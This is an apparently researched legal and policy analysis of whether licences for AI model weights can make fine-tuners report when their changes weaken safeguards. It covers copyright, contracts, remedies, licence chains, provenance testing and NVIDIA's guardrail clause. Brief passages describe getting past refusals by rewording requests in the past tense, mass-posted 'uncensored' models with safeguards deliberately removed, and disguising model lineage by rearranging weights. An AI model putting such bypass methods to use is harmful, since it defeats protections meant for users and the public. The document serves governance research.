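It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it does, copyright would be the licensor's strongest right, because it binds everyone who copies the weights, including people who never agreed to the license.

The argument for copyright in model weights starts from ordinary software. In Apple v. Franklin (1983), a federal appeals court held that copyright covers a program even in the form of 1s and 0s that only a machine reads. Weights are just as unreadable, and a fine-tuner copies the whole file, not just a functional part. The developer's staff also make many choices that shape the weights, such as what data to use and which answers to reward.

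Henderson and Lemley nevertheless think copyright probably doesn't protect weights in most cases. A program's 1s and 0s are translated from text a programmer wrote, whereas a training algorithm sets the weights and nobody chooses the individual numbers. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have "actually formed" a work's expressive elements. It compares prompting an AI model to instructing a commissioned artist, which doesn't make the customer an author. Henderson and Lemley think choosing training data is similar. American copyright also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation. If weights are simply a method for turning inputs into outputs, copyright doesn't protect them, however much creativity went into them.

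American courts do not appear to have ruled on a developer's copyright in its weights. The closest appellate decision is Thaler v. Perlmutter, about a picture for which Stephen Thaler had listed a machine as the only author. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Declining a case sets no precedent, so Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* overstates the effect when it describes the refusal as essentially applying the rule nationwide. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points out that the Court could still take up the question in another case. A developer would argue that it is the author of its weights, but Thaler had waived the equivalent argument about his picture, and the decision leaves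 open how much human involvement is enough.

On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, against the company behind a rival app, B612. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court protected Douyin's image-transformation model under unfair-competition law but not copyright law. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) quotes the court as treating the model's structure and parameters as "competitive interests". This reasoning would help a licensor more against a company that took its model than against the medical firm, which has permission to use the model and merely failed to send a report.

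European courts have considered whether weights contain illegal copies of the training data. In a case about OpenAI and song lyrics, a Munich court held that they can. The High Court in London rejected a similar argument by Getty Images, as The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright with its latest ruling* explains. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the American statute doesn't settle the question. None of this gives the licensor a right of its own. A licensor could claim that its weights are a copyrighted compilation of the training data, but it usually doesn't own that data, and the claim would help the authors who are suing AI companies.

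In the European Union, a separate right protects investment in databases and requires no author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) suggests that this right could cover a model's weights, as a collection of independently retrievable numbers. This seems doubtful, because a single weight is useless without the others. The EU's highest court also held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing lists, that the right protects investment in obtaining existing data, not in creating new data.

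The program that runs the model is a safer basis for copyright, but it gives the licensor little control because fine-tuners can usually run the same weights with somebody else's program.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law avoids the authorship problem. In the United States, weights delivered to the medical firm under a confidentiality agreement should qualify as a trade secret, because their value depends on others not having them and the licensor has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. The firm can sell access to its derivative model over the internet without disclosing the secret, since the clinics never receive the weights.

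A firm that fails to send a report hasn't misused a trade secret. Trade secret law becomes useful if the licensor ends the licence and the firm keeps using the weights. The licensor can then ask a court to order the firm to stop and to hand over its profits from the unauthorised use.

Publishing the weights ends trade secret protection, as does letting the firm distribute them freely, though the licensor's contract with the firm survives. The effect of a leak is less clear. The leaker is still liable, but once thousands of people have copies, a court has little secrecy left to protect. Trade secret law also allows a rival to reverse engineer a product it obtained lawfully.

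### Conditions and promises

A term in a copyright licence can be a condition or a promise, also called a covenant. A condition limits the permission, so someone who ignores it is copying without a licence and infringes copyright. Breaking a promise leaves the permission in place, so the licensor can sue only for breach of contract.

The difference matters most for remedies. An infringer may have to stop copying and destroy its copies. If the owner registered the work in time, it can also claim between $750 and $30,000 for the work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, without proving any loss. In a contract case, the licensor normally has to prove what the breach cost it. (An American developer must apply to register its weights before suing for infringement, so the Copyright Office would consider the authorship problem before a judge did.)

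In Jacobsen v. Katzer (2008), a group of hobbyists wrote free software for controlling model trains. A company copied some of their files into a commercial product, leaving out the authors' names and any description of its changes. The licence allowed people to modify and distribute the files "provided that" they met terms such as crediting the authors and describing their changes. The trial judge treated these terms as mere promises. The appeals court held that they were conditions, partly because "provided that" is traditional wording for a condition. The hobbyists could therefore sue for copyright infringement.

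MDY v. Blizzard (2010) limits when a licensor can claim copyright infringement over a broken licence term. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, prohibited bots, programs that play the game for a person. MDY sold one. Blizzard argued that players who used it had broken the licence, so they infringed copyright whenever their computers copied the game into memory. The appeals court disagreed, holding that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the conduct is connected to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Otherwise, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement by banning it in the licence.

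The specimen clause looks like a promise. It states that the fine-tuner "must send" the results, and the duty arises after the fine-tuner has already altered the model. A licensor that wanted a condition could write:

> The fine-tuner may distribute a derivative model that fails the test, provided that it has first sent the licensor the results.

This version ties the report to distribution, which is an exclusive right, but a court could still find the connection too weak. The notices in the model-train case were included with the files and identified the software's source, whereas a private report changes nothing about the copies people receive. The licensor's best reply draws on the bot case, where the judges accepted that using software without paying for it might be infringement, even though payment has no direct connection with copying. The licensor could argue that the report, like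 payment, is part of what the fine-tuner gives in exchange for the licence.

If copyright doesn't protect model weights, a fine-tuner that breaks a reporting condition doesn't infringe copyright, however the license is worded. The breach can still end the fine-tuner's permission under the contract and allow a trade secret claim if the fine-tuner keeps using the weights.

Blizzard did win a separate claim because MDY's bot evaded software designed to keep bots out. A licensor might argue that a fine-tuner who weakens refusals is likewise bypassing a digital lock. Henderson and Lemley think such a claim would probably fail. Refusals aren't much of a lock, since people can get past some of them just by rewording a request in the past tense.

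### Agreement by download

A contract claim requires an agreement, though it doesn't depend on copyright. The medical firm signed an agreement. For downloads, most American courts treat a click on an "I agree" button as agreement, and many treat continued use of a website the same way if the link to its terms was easy to see. Meta and Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion, both require a click on their official download pages. If an engineer clicks without authority, the employer may argue that it never agreed, but it will have trouble doing so after building a product on the model.

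Many people get a model from someone other than its developer. Henderson and Lemley describe third-party services that offer Stable Diffusion without displaying any terms, and re-uploaded copies of models with the licence altered or missing. Someone who takes such a copy has made no promise to the original developer. In Meta v. Bright Data (2024), Meta failed to enforce its terms against a company that had collected public Facebook and Instagram data without logging in. Downloading weights without having to agree to any terms looks similar.

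### Terms passed down a chain

Licensors try to reach later recipients by requiring each one to pass the terms on. Suppose the medical firm is allowed to share its model and gives it to a software company, which trains it further, and the new version fails the safeguard test. If the software company accepted the original licence, it owes the report. If the medical firm left the licence out, the licensor can sue the medical firm for that omission but has no contract with the software company. The licensor would then have to rely on copyright, since anyone who copies a copyrighted work needs permission. Open-source software licences have relied on copyright in this way for decades, but the approach may not work for model weights.

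Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue in *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* that software licences don't define machine-learning terms, and that someone could take a GPL-licensed model and keep their version closed without breaking the licence. Duan drafted a set of model licences to fix this, one of which applied copyleft both to altered weights and to models trained on the original's output. In December 2025 a board member of the Open Source Initiative questioned whether the output clause would have any effect under copyright law, and Duan withdrew that licence. In *Output derivatives clause* (2025), Duan accepted that the clause was hard to make work legally and that nobody could reliably verify whether a model had been trained on another's output.

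A reporting duty that covered models trained on the licensed model's output, as Ai2's did, would have the same weakness. A developer who trains on answers that other people have posted online has copied no weights and may never have seen the licence.

### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

Someone other than the licensor, such as a clinic that bought the medical model, might want to enforce the clause, arguing that a report would have led to a warning. In American law, an outsider can sometimes sue over a broken contract. In California, the outsider must show that benefiting it was a motivating purpose of the contracting parties, and that letting it sue fits what they reasonably expected.

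A California case is testing this question for open-source licences. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found GPL software on it. It asked Vizio for the source code, was dissatisfied with the answers and sued in 2021. The Conservancy sued as a customer, whereas copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases on this version of the GPL (DLA Piper, 2026). In a 2026 talk, *The Story of the Vizio Lawsuit*, it argued that Vizio's contract with the programmers obliges the company to give the code to whoever buys the television.

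Vizio argued that the GPL is only a copyright licence, which would have put the dispute in federal court. LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reports that a federal judge rejected this argument in May 2022 and sent the case back to state court.

On 4 December 2025 the state court provisionally ruled that Vizio owed the Conservancy the code, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). That ruling never became final. In an order of 23 December, *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc.* (2025), the Superior Court of California, County of Orange, sided with Vizio on a narrower issue, holding that this version of the GPL doesn't require manufacturers to let customers reinstall modified software on their devices.

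On 17 February 2026 the judge ruled that the main dispute must go to trial. According to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*, the judge considered it unsettled whether buyers can enforce the GPL, partly because the two sides dispute what the licence was meant to do. The Conservancy also claims that Vizio made it a direct promise through a television menu offering the code. Torque News' *TV Open Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard Source Code* reported that the trial was scheduled for 10 to 19 August 2026.

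Even a complete victory for the Conservancy would do little for the clinic. The GPL benefits people who receive the program, but under the specimen clause only the licensor receives the report. The contract could expressly allow customers to sue. The firm would resist that, and the licensor might too, because a clinic with access to the reports could ask why the licensor had done nothing about them.

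### When copyright law overrides a contract

The medical firm could admit that it broke the contract and argue that federal copyright law overrides the clause. Contract law in the United States is mostly state law, which gives way to federal law where they conflict. The Copyright Act expressly displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and it can also displace state-law claims that obstruct its purposes (conflict preemption). This defence may work even if the weights have no copyright. Many courts reason that when Congress leaves something unprotected, it means people to be free to copy it, and a company can't use a contract to remove that freedom.

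In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the maker of a telephone database sold a cheap version under a license that barred commercial use. A buyer put the listings online and charged for them. The Seventh Circuit enforced the restriction because a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Several other federal appeals courts have followed the decision.

The Second Circuit took a stricter view in Genius v. Google (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, didn't own the lyrics, but it accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. The court held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was using a contract claim to control copying.

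In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), federal trial judge William Alsup in California went further, relying on conflict preemption. Bright Data had collected public posts from X and sold them. X's users owned the posts and had given X only a non-exclusive licence, so Alsup held that X could not use its terms to exclude others as if it were the owner. He also found that the terms would have prevented fair use and restricted material that Congress had left free to use. Alsup objected to "a massive regime of adhesive terms" imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and said his ruling did not address negotiated contracts between sophisticated companies. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's decision.

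Courts seem more likely to enforce the specimen clause than any of these terms. It doesn't stop the firm from copying, changing or selling the model, and copyright gives nobody a right to receive test scores. It resembles a promise to pay, which courts seldom override. The Vizio case also offers some support, because a duty to hand over code is fairly close to a duty to hand over results. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the state court held that copyright law did not override the Conservancy's contract claim for source code.

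Making the duty to report a condition of the licence would weaken this defence. If a fine-tuner that fails to report loses permission to copy or distribute uncopyrighted weights, the contract starts to work as a private copyright. A licensor that doubts its copyright may therefore do better with a simple promise to report.

### Copyright misuse

If the licensor sues for infringement, the firm can plead copyright misuse, the defence that an owner has used its copyright to control something the copyright doesn't cover. In Lasercomb v. Reynolds (1990), a manufacturer had clearly copied Lasercomb's design software, but Lasercomb's standard licence barred customers from creating competing software for 99 years. The appeals court refused to enforce the copyright, even though the manufacturer had never agreed to that licence.

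The specimen clause alone is unlikely to be copyright misuse, since it leaves fine-tuners free to compete, but other terms in the licence could be. Llama 2's licence banned using the model's output to improve other language models, a restriction that Meta dropped with Llama 3.1. A term like that could defeat the licensor's whole infringement claim, including one about a missed report. A duty to return all improvements would also give a fine-tuner more grounds to argue misuse. Misuse is a defence to copyright claims and would not directly defeat a contract claim, where antitrust law sets the main limit on such terms.

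### What the licensor could win

The usual remedy for breach of contract is enough money to put the licensor where it would have been if the firm had reported, which may be very little. In a hypothetical case where investigating the fault would have cost $10,000 after a prompt report but cost $40,000 six months later, the licensor could claim the $30,000 difference. To claim for customers lost after bad publicity, it would have to show that the missing report caused the loss, and not the weakened model itself. It can't claim for harm to patients unless it had to compensate them. A clause requiring the firm to reimburse such payments would help the licensor recover them.

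The parties can agree on damages in advance. American courts generally uphold an agreed sum if it is a reasonable estimate of a loss that would be hard to prove, and strike it down if it is really a punishment. The loss from a missing safety report is very hard to prove, so $1,000 for each day of delay, up to $60,000, would have a good chance of being upheld. A court would probably strike down a flat $5 million charge for any late report, including one about a model that nobody used.

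**Termination** puts more pressure on a firm whose only product depends on the model. In hosted fine-tuning, the licensor can switch the model off, although it risks being sued if the contract didn't allow that. A firm that holds the weights can ignore a termination letter until a court intervenes. Termination also ends the relationship through which the licensor might have got the fault repaired, so it makes sense to give the firm time to correct the breach first.

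California's AI Transparency Act requires certain developers to include a licence term that makes licensees preserve a system's ability to mark AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A similar law for safeguard reports would make most of the copyright arguments unnecessary.

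A court order to send the report, known as specific performance, would remedy the breach better than money would. Software Freedom Conservancy asks for this remedy in the Vizio case and seeks no damages. Baker Botts thinks that the group might struggle to prove financial harm, but that the court could still order Vizio to provide the code. An order to hand over existing test results would be easy to obey and check. The licensor may get the results before any such order, because each side in an American lawsuit must usually give the other its relevant documents.

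An order to stop selling the model is harder to get. The licensor must normally show that it would suffer harm that money can't repair, and the judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. After the appeals court ruled for the model-train hobbyists in 2008, the trial judge still refused a preliminary injunction because they had offered no evidence of actual harm. A licensor would have a better chance if it could show that the medical model was giving patients instructions for a fatal overdose, because judges can consider danger to the public here, unlike in an antitrust case.

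**Takedown notices** don't require a lawsuit at first. Under American law, a copyright owner can ask a website to remove an infringing copy, and websites usually comply to protect themselves from liability. If the uploader objects, the site can restore the file unless the owner sues within about two weeks. The procedure covers only copyright, so a licensor can't properly use it against someone who merely broke a promise to report. In 2023, Meta sent such notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

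### A negotiated licence

The licensor can show that the medical firm signed the contract, had the test scores and did not report them for six months. It can sue for breach of contract without proving that anyone owns the weights. The firm's argument that copyright law overrides the clause is weak, especially because even Judge Alsup's ruling excluded negotiated contracts between sophisticated companies. A court would probably order the firm to hand over the scores and pay any damages specified in the contract. The firm would probably also lose its licence if the contract allowed termination.

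Better drafting would fix most of the remaining problems. The contract should require the test, count the 30 days from the date of the result, and let the licensor inspect the records. A licensor with customers abroad might also choose arbitration, because most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards more readily than foreign judgments. With these terms in place, the licensor may rarely need to sue, because a firm that depends on the next version of the model has good reason to report.

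### A public download

For a public download, enforcement depends heavily on where the fine-tuner got the weights. Someone who clicked "I agree" on the official page probably has a contract with the licensor, but to enforce it the licensor must find out who they are and that they failed the test. The terms are also standard ones offered to everyone, much like those in the X case, and the licensor may have no agreed damages or lost business to claim. It isn't worth suing a hobbyist with no money for failing to send a report.

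Someone who took the weights from another site, without seeing any terms, probably owes the licensor nothing unless copyright protects the weights. To win, the licensor would have to persuade the court that it does. Suing over one report would be a large risk, because if the licensor lost, every other user of its models would learn that they could ignore its licence too.

Developers have another reason to hesitate before suing. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so they benefit when courts refuse to enforce such terms. A developer that sued a downloader for breaching its standard terms might win, and publishers could then use the precedent against the developer.

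## How publishing the weights changes the duty

A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of its ways to make fine-tuners report. It can no longer cut off their access, it usually can't tell who is required to report, and fine-tuners can often switch to a similar model whose licence has no such duty. The developer can still download and test any derivative model posted publicly, so it would learn most from reports on models that companies keep private.

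### What the licensor can see and withdraw

The table compares the routes of access and adds a common arrangement in which a cloud company runs a published model for its customers.

| Route | What the licensor sees | What it can withdraw | What a report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training data, derivative model and traffic, within privacy limits | The model itself | Mainly the customer's plans |
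| Negotiated licence | What the contract lets it inspect | The right to use the weights, technical help, later versions | Test results and plans |
| Published weights run by a cloud host | What the host passes on | The host's permission, if the licence requires one | Test results, if somebody runs the test |
| Published weights, downloaded | Derivatives that people post publicly | Almost nothing | News of private derivatives |

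Under a negotiated licence, the threat of withholding the next version works only while that version stays private. If the developer publishes it, the medical firm can download it like anyone else.

Publication can also undermine a duty that a fine-tuner has already accepted. Suppose the medical firm signs a licence containing the specimen clause, and a year later the licensor publishes the same weights under a permissive licence. The firm could delete its copy, download the public one, repeat its fine-tuning and argue that only the public terms now apply. A carefully written contract would extend the duty to any copy of the model, wherever the firm got it. The firm would then have a duty that its competitors don't, and would probably ask the licensor to drop it.

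Developers of very large models keep some leverage because few fine-tuners can run the models themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the 1.56-terabyte weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. The newsletter Interconnected notes that anyone with enough computing power can run the model without dealing with Moonshot. But the licence, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, requires a separate agreement if a company sells access to models and its group revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it.

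Moonshot could use those agreements to require hosts to report changes. A host that serves a customer's fine-tuned version has the weights, knows who the customer is, and could run the safeguard test itself or stop serving the model. Databricks, a data and AI company, has terms for Kimi models that allow it to suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. Hosts would resist testing every customer's model for somebody else's benefit, and a customer that objected could move to a host in a country where Moonshot is unlikely to sue.

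This approach wouldn't reach most fine-tuners of small models, which can run on an ordinary computer. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion weights accounted for roughly three quarters of downloads. Automated systems that repeatedly download the same small model inflate that share, but small models are clearly popular.

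Hosting can also mean that developers never see the licence meant to bind them. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5. Cursor had reached K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks AI (Yuskeselieva, 2026, *Beyond the source code*). A developer who uses a model this way never downloads its files, so never comes across the licence among them. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, so Cursor may well have known its obligations. But a smaller customer could easily miss a reporting duty that appeared only in a file on the host's server.

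### How derivatives multiply

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees, using the parent model that each developer had listed. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants. Five fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies came directly from IBM's model. Only two of those fine-tunes had descendants of their own, but the family still reached five generations. The longest lines in the data ran to nearly 40 generations.

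Someone who fine-tunes a model four steps removed from IBM's may never have dealt with IBM. To comply with the specimen clause, they would have to work out which model counts as the original, then find its safeguard test and its score. Most people use models closer to the original, though. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads to models modified two or more times.

A model's licence often changes when others build on it. Among 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, Laufer and colleagues found a different licence on the child in 14.98%, or about 48,000 pairs. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive or copyleft ones. Google's older Gemma licence, which requires people to pass on its terms, was most often replaced by Apache or MIT. If each step from parent to child had a 15% chance of changing the licence, the original would remain after five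 steps only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). This estimate is rough because model families differ and some licences allow a fine-tuner to choose new terms. The study covers only the links that developers recorded, so it would miss any model whose developer concealed its origin.

A derivative model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording suggested that a program had written them. A licensor therefore can't rely on public documentation for the information a private report would contain.

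Copying also preserves models whose makers removed the safeguards on purpose, because the copies remain available after the original is taken down. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 such models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Three accounts had posted 52% of the copies. If the specimen clause treated a compressed copy as a derivative model, about 70% of the reports on these 11,635 models would come from people who had only repackaged someone else's model.

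The licensor wouldn't need many of those reports, because the people who make such models tend to advertise them. 10a Labs found its candidates largely by searching for telltale words in their names and descriptions, and a licensor could do the same. That search won't find the medical firm's model, because the firm has never posted it and nobody intended to weaken its refusals.

### Missing licence texts and notices

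Fine-tuners can't follow a reporting duty they never see. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether models labelled with the MIT, Apache or BSD licences included what those licences require. Of 4,077 models on Hugging Face, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications built on models that had both, 5.75% kept the model's notice.

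Developers do better on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, where 74.2% of the applications in the same audit had both the licence text and a notice. GitHub users usually put a licence file at the top of a project, whereas Hugging Face users usually just pick a label. The missing text may do little harm when the label says "MIT", because anyone can look up that licence. It would matter much more if the licence had an unusual duty, such as reporting test results, because a fine-tuner who saw only the label would have no reason to suspect the duty existed.

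Licence terms written specifically for AI rarely reach the finished application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. When the model had a machine-learning licence, such as Llama's, the application also had one in only 4.2% of cases. Most of those applications had a permissive licence instead. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model, 314 had a different category of licence from the model's.

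These figures probably overstate how many people broke the rules. The researchers compared labels, and a developer may put an MIT label on its application's code while still respecting the separate licence of a model that the code downloads. Even so, a person who builds on the application sees the permissive label and no sign that the model has other terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit by much the same team, reported that 35.5% of model-to-application steps replaced restrictive clauses with permissive terms.

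A licensor could improve matters by requiring people to accept the duty and give contact details before downloading, as Ai2 did, though some might get a copy elsewhere as a result.

### Tracing a derivative model to its parent

A licensor that can't rely on labels may be able to recognise derivatives of its model by their behaviour. Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative tends to respond in many of the same ways as the original.

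Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, present a statistical test for whether one model was derived from another. The test doesn't require access to the weights. The tester gives both models the same short, random prompts, chosen so that the next word isn't obvious, and counts how often they produce the same next token. Because unrelated models sometimes agree too, the tester also compares the suspect with several unrelated control models. The suspect counts as a derivative only if it agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with any of the controls.

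Suppose the medical firm's model agrees with the licensor's on 600 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 400. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance. If the firm's model had agreed with the control on 590 prompts, the licensor would have no case.

The test found 80–90% of the true derivatives in two collections totalling more than 600 models, and 90–95% of the models it identified as derivatives were correctly identified. The largest model had 4 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that the fine-tuner wasn't trying to evade the test. Heavy retraining or deliberate disguise can hide that one model derives from another, and two unrelated models trained on similar data can look alike.

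The test is less reliable when a licensor searches a whole site instead of checking one suspected model. Suppose it tests 10,000 models, 100 of which are derived from its own. If the test finds 85 of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,900, the licensor gets 85 correct matches and 99 false ones, so it would need other evidence before accusing anyone. *Stemma* (2026), a newer tracing method, includes results at a 1% false-alarm rate because a wrong claim of descent can have serious legal and reputational consequences.

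If the weights are available, the comparison can be much more accurate. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that started from different ones end up with weights that don't correspond. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair, even when one model had been heavily fine-tuned. Those tests fail if someone deliberately rearranges the weights to avoid detection. The paper also offers a more robust test for that case, but it lacks the same mathematical guarantee.

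Knowing that two models are related doesn't show which came first, or whether both descend from a third. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that existing methods often fail to tell closely related models apart. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to work out the order of descent from the changes that each round of fine-tuning leaves behind. Its method needs no help from the original developer, unlike a watermark, which the developer must build into the model's output beforehand.

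Tracing can't show whether a safeguard has weakened, who weakened it or whether that person ever accepted the licence. The licensor has to test the safeguard separately, and it must know that the model exists and be able to query it, which rules out a model that a company uses only internally. In Cursor's case, an outside developer identified Composer 2's base model within hours of the launch from a clue in the service's responses, but this gave Moonshot no information about Composer 2's refusals.

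Disclosure rules could fill part of this gap more easily than statistics. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen of two US House committees have proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers identify the models behind a product. A licensor that saw such a list could ask the right company about its safeguards, but the company would still need to have tested them.

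### NVIDIA's guardrail term

The chipmaker NVIDIA has instead tried to protect safeguards in published models with a term that ends the licence of anyone who weakens them. The term's history shows how hard it is to word.

The *NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement* released on 14 June 2024 had no such term. A user's licence for a model ended automatically only if the user filed a lawsuit claiming that the model infringed a copyright or patent. NVIDIA encouraged users to reduce harm to others but set no penalty for failing to do so.

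By 28 April 2025, NVIDIA (2025) had added a clause under which a user's rights "will automatically terminate" if the user bypassed, disabled or weakened a safety guardrail in the model. The clause made no exception for accidents, and it is unclear from the clause whether trained refusals count as a guardrail. If they do, a firm like the one in the medical example would have lost its licence by training on blunt dialogues, quite possibly without noticing.

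In the version of 24 October 2025, NVIDIA (2025) limited the penalty to users who weaken a guardrail "without a substantially similar Guardrail appropriate for your use case". The medical firm could now keep its licence by restoring the refusals, or perhaps by adding a filter that did the same job. NVIDIA did not say how to decide whether a guardrail is substantially similar.

On 2 April 2026 NVIDIA (2026) released a separate licence, the *NVIDIA Open Model Agreement*, which has no guardrail term and describes its grant as irrevocable. This didn't by itself remove the guardrail term from models already under the older licence. NVIDIA gave no reason in the four texts for any of these changes.

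None of the versions required a report. A reporting requirement would have worked badly with the April 2025 wording, because a fine-tuner that told NVIDIA about a weakened guardrail would have been admitting that it no longer had a licence. The October wording gives fine-tuners a reason to repair the model but not to report the problem. A licensor that wants both repairs and reports would do better to let fine-tuners keep their licence if they report promptly and fix the fault within a set time.

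The term might also not bind anyone after the first fine-tuner. Under the October 2025 text, anyone who distributes NVIDIA's original model must include the agreement, but a fine-tuner may offer its derivative model under different terms. People who receive only the derivative may never learn that a guardrail condition existed.

### Switching to another model

A fine-tuner that dislikes a reporting duty can start from another published model, such as Gemma 4 or OLMo, whose Apache licence has no such duty. If a developer adds the duty to its newest model, fine-tuners can also stay with the previous version under the old terms.

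Fine-tuners have changed their preferred models quickly. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new derivatives built on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% by February 2026. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share built on Meta's Llama fell from 44% to 11%, while the share built on Alibaba's Qwen rose to 69%. These figures exclude compressed copies and models with very few downloads. They show that fine-tuners are willing to switch models, but not that licences caused them to switch.

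The best recent evidence of why companies move comes from a joint investigation published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. The committees concluded that American businesses increasingly choose Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The chairmen want to restrict these models and relied heavily on three companies, so the investigation can't show how common the practice is, but what the companies told them is still informative.

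Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS. The developers therefore had no negotiated contract that could include a reporting duty, and no payments that could show them who was using their models.

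DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. A licensor that introduced an unwelcome duty could lose most of that business within weeks. A light duty might not have that effect, because the reasons the committees reported were mainly price and performance, and sending in two test scores costs little compared with the savings from a cheaper model.

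However, the fine-tuners with the most to hide have the strongest reason to switch to another model. If they do, the licensor's reports will come mainly from careful firms and will make its derivatives look safer than the market as a whole. Removing safeguards also costs too little to keep people from switching. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the computing cost at a few thousand dollars for a leading Chinese open-weight model.

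Public policy could narrow the choice of models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Firms in those fields would still have American models under permissive licences. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies to keep ignoring safety to lower their upfront costs. If he is right, a licensor could keep more fine-tuners by lowering the cost of the duty, for instance by running the test for them, than by appealing to their sense of responsibility.

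### Whether a licence with a reporting duty can be open source

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the most widely accepted definitions of open source. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires that people be able to study, modify and share a system, and to use it for any purpose without asking permission. As Yuskeselieva explains, the developer must also supply the model's weights, the complete code for training and running it, and detailed information about its training data, all under terms that the OSI approves.

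The specimen clause doesn't plainly conflict with the definition, because it requires a report after the fact rather than permission. The OSI has approved the Reciprocal Public License, which also requires notice to the original developer. A version that banned distribution until the licensor had received the results would be harder to defend, and one that let the licensor refuse permission would not meet the definition.

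That approval is a fairly weak precedent, since the Free Software Foundation rejects the same licence and a compulsory private report would fail Debian's informal tests. Many developers would refuse to call a licence with that requirement open source even if the OSI approved it, and a company that called it open source would probably face the complaints that Ai2 heard about Dolma.

A reporting duty wouldn't cost most open-weight developers their open-source status, because they already don't release the training code and data information that the definition requires. Some no longer call their models open source. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently describes Kimi K3 as "open weight" in its own materials. For a developer like that, the practical drawback of a reporting duty is losing fine-tuners to models with simpler terms.

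A developer that does want the label can leave the duty out of the public licence and ask for voluntary reports. It could offer free testing or help with repairs in return. It could also require reports in a separate contract for something it still controls, such as technical support or early access to the next model. A fine-tuner that wanted none of these benefits could still use the published weights without telling anyone.

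## Whether reports would reduce harm, and who should receive them

The safety argument for a reporting duty rests on four premises:

1. Licensors do not know how fine-tuners alter their models.
2. If they knew, they could prevent some harm.
3. Fine-tuners would report enough of the risky changes.
4. The benefit would exceed the cost.

The argument needs all four. They are most plausible for accidental damage to models that companies run privately, and much less plausible when people remove safeguards on purpose. The licensor is usually the only recipient that can correct the original model, but a fine-tuner may be more reluctant to tell it than any other company.

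### What licensors don't know

A licensor can't see a derivative model that a firm runs only on its own servers. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that fine-tuners may know little about how the original developer trained the model, and so may weaken a safeguard without noticing. The developer also can't foresee every change that others will make.

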